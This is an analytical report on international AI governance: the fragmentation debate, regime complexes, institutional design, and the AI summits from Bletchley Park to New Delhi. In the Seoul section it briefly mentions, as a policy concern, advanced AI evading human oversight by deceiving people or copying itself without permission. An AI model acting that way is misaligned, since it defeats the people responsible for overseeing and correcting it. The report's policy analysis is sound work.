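# International forums for AI governance: institutional designs and the problem of fragmentation

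## Fragmentation in AI governance and the forums that might reduce it

International AI governance is the collection of rules, pledges and meetings through which governments try to coordinate how people build and use artificial intelligence. No single organisation is in charge of it; many bodies with different members and purposes work on it at once, and by 2026 their meetings had begun to overlap. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the G7, the United Nations, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and China each convened governments on AI within roughly six weeks that summer. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met at Évian in France in mid-June. On 6 and 7 July the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. The ITU,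 a UN agency, opened its own AI summit in the same city on the Dialogue's second day. Ten days later China held a conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. A small foreign ministry with one or two people working on AI could hardly have followed all four meetings.

A series of AI summits runs alongside these meetings. It began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moves to a new host government each time. Whether such a series could produce texts that governments agree on, and whether those texts would make the other bodies fit together better, depends on what is wrong with having so many bodies. Scholars disagree about this, and some think that not much is wrong.

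### Fragmentation, regime complexes and clubs

Governance is fragmented when many bodies make rules on the same subject and none has authority over the others. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that the same arrangement can be called "fragmentation", which suggests a defect, or "decentralisation", which suggests a virtue.

Political scientists use the word *regime* for the principles, rules and procedures that states come to expect of one another in some area, such as trade or whaling. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions, without a hierarchy, that govern the same broad issue. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes that breeders and drug companies use, over which institutions for trade, farming and biodiversity all claimed authority.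 Cihon and colleagues use a somewhat stricter definition, which requires at least three regimes with overlapping members whose interactions may cause problems. Fragmentation refers to the division of governance among separate institutions, and the term "regime complex" draws attention to how those institutions affect one another. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues concluded in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI governance is already a regime complex. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that it will remain one, with several institutions in several functional areas rather than a single solution.

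States can exploit fragmentation through forum shopping, which means choosing the body most likely to give them the result they want. If no existing body suits them, they may found a new one to contest the rules of an existing one. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane named this competitive regime creation in 2014.

Forums also differ in who can join. A club limits membership by shared values, capability or invitation. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, is a club whose founding statement ties AI to human rights and to the democratic values its members share. A universal forum, such as the UN's Global Dialogue, is open to every state.

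### What a meeting can leave behind

Most of these forums end in a document, and the documents ask very different things of the governments that attended.

A chair's summary is an account of a meeting that the chair issues on his or her own authority. No participant has to accept it, so the chair can record a disagreement, or a conclusion that half the participants disliked. Because the summary commits governments to nothing, none can later be accused of breaking a commitment.

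A negotiated text is a document whose wording governments have bargained over and adopted, whether or not it is legally binding. Declarations, communiqués and joint statements are all negotiated texts, and the choice of name matters little. They create political commitments, so other governments can embarrass a government that ignores one but cannot take it to court. Many forums adopt such texts by consensus, meaning without a vote if no participant formally objects, which lets any participant block them. Other forums let governments decline to sign, as the United Kingdom and the United States did at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A group of states may also announce its own commitment at a summit without asking the rest to agree. Diplomats call such a commitment a gift basket.

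The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, without every state's agreement, but on matters like AI they are only recommendations. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) lists how several of them passed. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development without a vote, and in July it did the same for a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. But states insisted on voting on a December 2023 resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It passed by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, including China's. Even adoption without a vote can hide a good deal of resentment. The Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement of September 2024 with a chapter on digital governance, was adopted without a vote even though Russia, Iran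 and four other states were reluctant and there was a last-minute attempt to stop it.

A treaty is the strongest of these documents because it legally binds the states that ratify it. To ratify a treaty, a state gives formal consent through its own domestic procedure; a signature alone is usually not enough. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but nearly everything else that governments have agreed internationally about AI is soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. Natorski adds that although companies and civil society groups now take part in many of the meetings, states still set the agenda, negotiate the wording and control what happens afterwards.

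### How crowded the field is

In *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic measurement of international AI institutions. They recorded the same characteristics for more than a hundred institutions so that they could compare them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), summarises their finding that the institutions have no hierarchy, are clustered in Europe and are only weakly differentiated by function.

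Geith's conference paper *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, which seems to be an early version of the project, explains the approach. It describes a regime complex along four dimensions: scale (the number of institutions), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how far they overlap and connect), and hierarchy (whether any ranks above the others). The dataset for that version runs from 2015 to 2024.

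The three findings raise different concerns. Without a hierarchy, nobody can settle overlaps between bodies. Weak differentiation by function suggests that many bodies do similar work. The European concentration fits with Natorski's observation that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations, so there are too many frameworks and too few participants. But a map of structure cannot show whether any two bodies contradict each other. It also leaves out what the bodies stand for, as Guey and colleagues note, and it predates the newest ones.

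Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to fill that gap with a smaller sample of fifteen instruments and institutions. For each one they scored the emphasis its founding document places on several principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 per principle, and then computed an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. Negative scores indicate a leaning towards rights and safety, and positive scores a leaning towards sovereignty and development. Each case also has a breadth score, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership. The table gives ten of the fifteen cases. The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of mostly rich economies. UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil,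 Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Hiroshima Process is the G7's code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most powerful of the day.

| Instrument or institution | Who may enter | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | regional | −2.0 | 0.33 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | states with shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | states with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 |
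| OECD AI Principles | states with the required capability | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | club | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Seoul summit declaration | club | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | every state | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | every state | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| African Union AI strategy | regional | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | club | +2.0 | 0.40 |

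The division may be less neat than it looks. Guey and colleagues chose their cases so that each of four blocs would be represented, which builds some of the separation into the sample. They did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. The index also subtracts one set of values from another, so a document can score zero by stressing both sets or neither. The UN scores zero because its bodies stress both, pairing development with human rights. Still, none of the eight Western and like-minded cases puts the gap in AI capability between rich and poor countries at the centre of its agenda, while six of the other seven do, and this pattern would probably hold if the cases were scored again.

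### Would one organisation be better?

The obvious remedy for fragmentation is centralization. In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organization that inspects nuclear facilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. According to Natorski, a review published the same year by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

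Three years earlier, Cihon and colleagues had asked what the history of other fields suggests about governing a subject through a single institution, but they did not address what an AI organisation should look like. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), is near the centralised end of the spectrum, and environmental policy is much nearer the decentralised end.

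The best argument for centralising AI governance is that a central body can hold more political power. The WTO's rules, such as the duty to treat all member states equally, grew so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental policy had no central body with authority over its treaties, and some worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut greenhouse gases. Governments did not resolve the contradiction until the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

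Cihon and colleagues raise the counterargument themselves. The WTO, like the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, had the express support of the United States, and its strength may simply have come from American power. Events bore this out in December 2019, two months before their paper appeared, when the WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. An AI organisation could therefore copy the WTO's charter and get none of its authority, unless the leading AI powers wanted it to have some.

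A single central body should also, in theory, be more efficient than many separate ones. States that join hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements must pay for travel, monitoring and reports for each, and each agreement's staff repeats work that others have done. Lawyers call this treaty congestion. The burden is heaviest for poor countries and civil society groups, which may drop out altogether. But a new central body takes years of diplomatic attention to set up and can pull discussions away from organisations that have built up experience, while any savings come only later.

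Central institutions tend to be slow to build, though law has sometimes kept pace with technology. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Uruguay Round also produced rules on services and intellectual property and created the WTO. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and did not enter into force until 2005. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be harder than most subjects, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and because companies know more than governments do.

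A central body can be brittle. The International Labour Organization struggled greatly to reform its own rule-making in the 1990s. A single body is also easier to lobby, and the World Health Organization came under undue corporate influence during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. A regime complex fails completely only if all of its parts fail at once. But having many forums protects less against lobbying than it might seem to, since only powerful actors can afford to send people to all of them. Brittleness also depends on how an agreement is drafted. Negotiators can include sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation or room to add new modules, and Cihon and colleagues think such devices have often worked.

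International agreements also face a trade-off between broad participation and strict obligations. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate wanted the United States to join but expected the Senate to reject any treaty with strict obligations. They therefore let each country set its own pledge and had the others review it, so that an American president could join without Senate approval. This weakened every party's duties, and the United States still left. The trade-off is awkward for AI because the states that lead in the technology also have the most reason to resist limits on it.

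Smaller groups can secure commitments from countries outside a broader agreement. The US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, for example, obtained non-binding climate pledges from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, and some scholars credit it with helping climate policy advance. It ended in 2011, however, so it is limited evidence for this approach. A related option is to split a large subject into separate agreements and let each power join those it finds acceptable. Institutions can also start with a narrow scope or shallow commitments and expand both over time, as the trade and ozone regimes did.

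Cihon and colleagues find the evidence most mixed on forum shopping. When developing countries tried to take up intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference, richer states moved the issue first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. The United States has backed most successful moves of this kind, but weaker players have also used the tactic. Campaigners against landmines, frustrated by slow talks in the established disarmament forum, went outside it and secured the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans the weapons. The treaty is stringent, but the United States, Russia and China, whose participation would have counted most, have never joined.

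Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. After the United States vetoed it in the G7 in 2019, the sponsors moved the talks to the OECD, which led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020. In 2024, GPAI's members agreed to merge its work with the OECD's. It seems fair to read this episode either as a delay of several years caused by forum shopping or as consolidation that no one directed.

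Cihon and colleagues took neither side. They concluded that a well-designed central body could do good, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would be hard to dislodge. In the meantime, they recommended monitoring whether the outputs of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies take steps to complement one another, and whether new arrangements arise to fill gaps. They suggested using surveys of practitioners, analysis of who cites whom, and software that compares texts for contradictions. The mapping by Geith and colleagues is related work, but it describes structure. A sustained record of actual conflicts between AI bodies would do more to settle the argument over centralization than another map.

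### The case for many centres

Later writers have mostly moved towards accepting fragmentation. They often start from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's 2010 argument for polycentric governance of climate change, in which many decision-making centres act independently while taking account of one another. Such centres can act at different scales without waiting for a global deal, try out different policies and learn from the results.

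Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published in February 2025, calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and argues that a distributed network brings redundancy, resilience and diversity. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) give similar advice but are more pessimistic. They would strengthen the weak regime complex that already exists and improve its coordination, because they think AI is too central to the rivalry between states, international institutions work too badly and governments disagree too much about priorities for anything more ambitious to succeed.

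Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* suggests how scattered bodies could coordinate when none can give orders. It describes instruments as "anchors", which provide a common basis, and "hooks", which attach other instruments to it. The reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, under which AI companies report on how they handle risks, can anchor other risk management tools and also hook into the transparency duties of the EU AI Act. On this view, the system can hold together without everyone converging on the same rules. The idea is attractive, but it depends on somebody maintaining the anchors. Governments updated the Hiroshima framework in May 2026, but a month later, as Tanner and colleagues note, the texts that G7 leaders adopted at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

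Others doubt that the great powers are the right place to look for cooperation. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports that regional forums, together representing 62% of the world's economy, are pursuing shared safety outcomes in practical ways that suit local needs. This is good evidence that cooperation can continue despite the rivalry, but it doesn't show that the regional arrangements fit together. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes furthest and tells companies to learn to live with incompatible national rules. That may be sound advice for a company with a large legal department, but a small government might well see it differently.

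*The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, offers forum designers a useful correction to the habit of treating complexity as simply good or simply bad. It argues that the effects depend on why actors turn an overlap between institutions into an open conflict over norms. Two institutions can cover the same subject for decades without conflict if no actor wants one.

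### Duplicated effort, conflicting rules, rival blocs

People use "fragmentation" for at least three different troubles, and a shared text would help with them to very different degrees.

Duplicated effort is the mildest problem that fragmentation causes. Several bodies do the same work, which takes extra money, staff and attention from everyone involved. There are now two international scientific assessments of AI, the International AI Safety Report and the report of the UN's scientific panel. They cover overlapping risks, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Some of this effort is wasted, but not all of it. At a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants saw views of AI risk converging across forums and attributed this partly to the major reports, including these two, which raise many of the same issues.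 Governments can reduce duplication modestly by agreeing in writing, for instance, that one body's assessment will serve several forums, or that a new meeting will take up a question only from where an older one left it. Staff, more than drafters, then have to hold the organisations to the agreement.

Fragmentation can also involve conflicting rules, where an actor cannot comply with one rule without breaking another, or can do so only at great expense. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that national approaches range from light-touch frameworks to binding law such as the EU AI Act, and that without coordination they could become incompatible and raise the cost of compliance. Most of this conflict, actual or potential, is in national and regional law. International forums' declarations on AI are mostly too general to conflict with other rules.

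A shared text is best suited to this problem, provided it is specific. Governments could agree on a definition of advanced AI, on a common format for reporting incidents, or on accepting one another's safety tests. Another list of principles would do little. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 sets of ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that apparent agreement on a few principles concealed wide disagreement about what those principles meant. Natorski finds the same few themes in the texts of the UN, the OECD, the summits and the military AI conferences, which all say that AI opens a new era, is inevitable, and brings both opportunities and risks. The forums already share a vocabulary but have not agreed on what it requires a government or a company to do.

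The hardest case is rival blocs, where states build separate institutions because they want different things or fear each other. In late June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI at a Washington summit on technology supply chains, and the signing in Shanghai followed in July. Guey and colleagues see a second pole forming around sovereignty and development. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) instead separates commercial AI from strategic and military AI. On its account, commercial AI has a regime complex, in which standards bodies, regulators and companies overlap and bargain but share some basic commitments. Strategic and military AI lacks one because its institutions are opposed security structures, such as NATO's military programmes and China's, with mutually exclusive aims and no direct contact through which trust could grow.

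That may overstate the separation, since states do vote on common texts about military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by 159 to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. But the broad distinction fits the record. The United States and China each got a resolution on AI for development through the Assembly in 2024 without a vote, yet two years later they were gathering signatures for separate projects. A shared text is unlikely to dissolve the blocs, because it doesn't change what governments want. At most, it can plausibly identify a few subjects on which both sides would rather have a rule than not, and give their officials a reason to keep meeting.

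### Five choices that shape a forum

Whether a forum can produce a useful, specific text depends partly on how its founders set it up. In 2001 Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued that states deliberately choose an institution's features, such as who may join and how members make decisions, to suit the problem they are trying to solve. Forums as different as a leaders' summit and a treaty conference can be compared on five such choices.

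The host convenes the meeting, usually chairs it and often leads the drafting. Some forums have a permanent host, while others have a rotating host, a government that organises and chairs one meeting before passing the role on. The G7, the G20 (a larger group that includes the main emerging economies) and treaty conferences call the role the presidency. To ease the handover, some forums form a troika of the previous, current and next hosts. The UN's Global Dialogue had two co-chairs in 2026, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

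A secretariat is the staff who keep a forum's records, prepare its meetings and follow up on commitments between meetings. It may belong to an international organisation, as at the ITU's summit, or consist of a few officials on loan from the host. Without one, each host starts with whatever files the previous host hands over.

Participants are the states that may attend a forum and, separately, those that must agree before it can adopt a text. The two groups can differ. At Évian, the French government brought in partner countries such as India and Kenya, and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, but the declarations came from the G7's leaders.

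Agenda refers to the subjects a forum takes up and who chooses them. A host may be free to choose a new theme each time, or earlier decisions may limit the choice. A narrow agenda makes specific wording easier, but a broad one gives more governments a reason to attend. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN's organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

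Frequency covers how often a forum meets and how long its mandate lasts. A yearly meeting gives negotiators a deadline and a chance to return to unfinished wording, but it also takes up the time of the officials who would have to carry out the previous year's agreements. Related bodies can also have mandates of different lengths. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue that the panel informs, in New York in May 2027.

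## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits have a rotating host and little other structure. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the series has no secretariat, no governing framework, no open procedure for picking the next host and no official check on whether governments kept their promises from the last meeting. Each host decides whom to invite, what to put on the agenda and how much weight to give the previous summit's text. The name also changes with the host. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

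### Bletchley Park, 2023

The first summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. According to UVEK (2026), the Swiss ministry preparing the 2027 summit, then British prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development and its safety risks. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) gives the aim as finding next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the British term for advanced AI.

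Sunak kept the meeting small, with about 100 attendees according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including China, which Sunak invited over objections from members of his own party.

The countries agreed to a declaration on the opening day, so British officials must have settled its wording with other governments beforehand. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misuse them deliberately or lose control of them. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, with better tests and more transparency from companies. They accepted that national approaches might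 differ. They also asked developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not set any level of danger at which a developer should stop. New Zealand, which had not attended the summit, joined the declaration in October 2024.

On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), lists leaders of ten countries and the EU alongside executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other companies. China is not on the list. From the start, then, a wide group agreed on general language about risk, while a smaller group, made up of the G7 and a few close partners, did the practical work.

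### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. UVEK notes that it was more modest than the first, with fewer senior politicians. The Korean government added innovation and inclusivity to the British theme of safety. The summit produced several texts, each with its own signatories, instead of one declaration.

Leaders met by video on the first day. Their text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), came from the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley. It supported creating AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and noted a set of company commitments.

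Ministers from a larger group met in person the next day. Twenty-seven countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They included Mexico and New Zealand, which had not joined the Bletchley Declaration, but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which had. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but joined none of the agreements.

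The ministers were much more specific than their predecessors. They described two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk. One is meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify risk thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The wording is tentative ("plan", "with the ambition of"), but this is the only place in the four summits' main texts where governments gave themselves a specific task on the risks of advanced AI and a date for it.

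There is little evidence that precise thresholds drove China away, because China had also been outside the leaders' session and the Bletchley testing group, neither of which involved thresholds.

### Paris, 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French government wanted to move the discussion away from risk. According to UVEK, the summit focused on the measures needed to use AI in the public interest worldwide and on presenting France as a centre of technology. More than 1,000 people attended.

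Preparation for the Paris summit was longer and more open than for the earlier summits. A working group on governance brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups for seven months. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describe the task as finding points of consensus and mapping what AI governance needs. That is useful, but it isn't the same as negotiating a declaration, and Hickok and colleagues judge that the Paris working groups had variable influence.

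The final wording was settled quickly. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, opened a written vote on endorsing the statement on 5 February and twice extended the deadline. *End of Written Procedure* (Council of the European Union, 2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. A day later the Council circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025) as the text leaders would adopt in Paris, with only a small change to the title. By then, a government with doubts had little room to alter it.

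The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the summit's statement. Its priorities were access to AI, openness, fair competition, jobs and the environment. The summit also launched an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to study how much energy AI uses. On safety, the statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It contained no thresholds and did not mention the proposals that ministers had hoped to prepare, although France had joined the ministers' statement in Seoul.

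The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, apparently for different reasons. The United States published no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their grip on American technology companies. The statement called for more global governance, and its title contained the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", two ideas that the three-week-old Trump administration was removing from American policy. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. It denied that it was simply following the United States, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

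Taken at face value, these objections conflict. Stronger language on security and governance might have won over the United Kingdom but probably not the United States.

### New Delhi, 2026

India's summit in February 2026 was much larger than its predecessors, with 600,000 participants according to the official figure cited by Alanoca and Okolo. They note that it was also the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. The Indian government organised it around seven themes, or "chakras", including skills, science and access to computing. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the summit as a showcase for Indian technology and an attempt to present India as an alternative partner to the United States and China, with an emphasis on using AI in developing countries.

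Access to the summit did not guarantee civil society groups any influence. The Indian government ran working groups and included civil society sessions in the official programme. But Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to an audience that included heads of state and company executives.

It is hard to tell from outside how far governments bargained over the declaration. The EU's member states received a "revised" version on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. That draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the European Union, 2026), is almost word for word what governments endorsed, apart from a blank for the number of countries and some later corrections to spelling and grammar, so any serious bargaining had finished by then. India kept the list of endorsers open. News On AIR's *India-AI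 Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. The version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran.

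Changes in wording from earlier texts explain much of the turnout. The new text drops the Paris statement's words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and its concern about market concentration. It does not contain the words "governance", "regulation" or "human rights". It uses "voluntary" ten times, while the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement never use the word. The signatories "take note" of something six times, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging it without approving it. Most of the things they note are themselves optional, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and an online collection of successful uses that other countries can copy.

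The declaration also offers something to each of the main players and requires no government to give anything up. It promises respect for national sovereignty, a phrase that China and India both favour. On security, it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which suits the United States. The first operative section, on affordable access to AI, is for developing countries. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government saw no contradiction in endorsing the declaration.

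The long list of endorsers is therefore weak evidence of agreement. But it shows that nearly every government that matters for AI was still willing to endorse a document from this summit series, which was not assured after Paris.

### Risk thresholds through four texts

The treatment of severe risk shows most clearly what changed as the summits moved from host to host.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministers' statement | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
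|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries on the day, without the US and UK | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
| Severe risks of advanced AI | Possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | General support for trust and safety | None |
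| Thresholds and frameworks | Safety testing and national policies based on risk | Governments to seek proposals for thresholds before Paris | Notes earlier voluntary commitments | None; recognises voluntary measures led by industry |
| Earlier summits | First in the series | Acknowledges Bletchley and builds on it | Praises Bletchley and Seoul | Not mentioned |

Governments strengthened the commitment once, between Bletchley and Seoul, when they moved from a general interest in testing to a plan for thresholds. They let the deadline pass in Paris and dropped the subject in New Delhi. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", though "risk" appears nearly twenty times in the Bletchley Declaration.

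Chatham House blames overcrowding, arguing that as the summits took in more countries, companies and causes, safety had to compete with promises to spread AI faster. It argues that solutions are more likely to come from smaller meetings of experts or neighbouring states, and that larger gatherings can adopt them later. Overcrowding fits the New Delhi summit well. But the number of participants can't be the whole explanation, because China was among the endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration, which included a reference to catastrophe, and the smaller Seoul group had only one country fewer than Bletchley's original 28.

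The Paris summit seems to have left out thresholds mainly because the host was free to choose the theme. France and India had both promised in Seoul to work on thresholds, but as hosts they wanted summits about other things, and the series had no staff or standing agenda to keep thresholds under discussion. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 surely made any text on risk harder to agree, but it does not explain the omission in Paris. The French government chose its theme while Joe Biden was still president, and the text that Donald Trump's administration rejected already had no thresholds in it. In New Delhi, the wish to win the support of both great powers was probably the other reason thresholds were left out.

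Military AI has a separate series of summits with rotating hosts. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. The summits' texts are not binding, but they have become more concrete over time. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul, but China did not. The A Coruña text set out 20 principles. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, and neither the United States nor China did.

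Two weeks later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Military AI is a more sensitive subject, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone. Still, the AI summits gained signatures as their declarations became less demanding, while the military series lost them as its texts became more demanding.

### What the companies did

Companies made the most concrete promise of the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it tests for severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that threshold. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks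 below the threshold.

This left the companies to set their own thresholds. Governments were working on shared thresholds that might have provided a standard for judging the companies' own, but the Paris summit adopted none. Governments had only "noted" the companies' commitments in the leaders' declaration, so none took on a duty to enforce them.

At the February 2025 deadline, a civil society tracker rated six of the original sixteen companies compliant, four partly compliant and six not compliant. Later that year METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the tracker also judged the content of the frameworks and METR's list includes companies that joined the commitments after Seoul.

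The deadline seems to have had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before leaders gathered in Paris. Some of these companies might have written one anyway, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

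Lawmakers then took up the idea of safety frameworks, which had disappeared from the summit declarations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls on developers of the most capable models to adopt one. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish one. The idea therefore has more force in 2026 than it had at the Seoul summit, at least in two important jurisdictions.

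In New Delhi, companies made new and much milder pledges to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. People have already begun to confuse these pledges with the New Delhi Declaration. *Building Momentum*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, credits the declaration with an emphasis on usage data and multilingual models, but the declaration mentions neither. The Partnership has also promised to track what governments and companies agreed at all four summits and how far they have carried it out. That would fill an obvious gap, although a nonprofit cannot compel governments to answer its questions.

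### The safety report and the institutes

Two projects have carried on between summits, and both have staff of their own.

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit, where governments supported a review of the science and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version, called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, appeared before the Seoul summit. The ministers in Seoul noted it and looked forward to the final version, which came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition followed in February 2026, also shortly before a summit. More than 100 experts contribute to the report. A panel nominated by governments and international organisations advises them, and a secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute supports the work.

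The report summarises evidence and does not recommend particular policies. This has probably helped it survive changes of host, since nobody has to renegotiate it when the summit's theme changes. Chatham House argues that reports led by scientists can build trust across political divides, but also notes that the United States did not back this one, even though American companies build many of the models it covers. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report.

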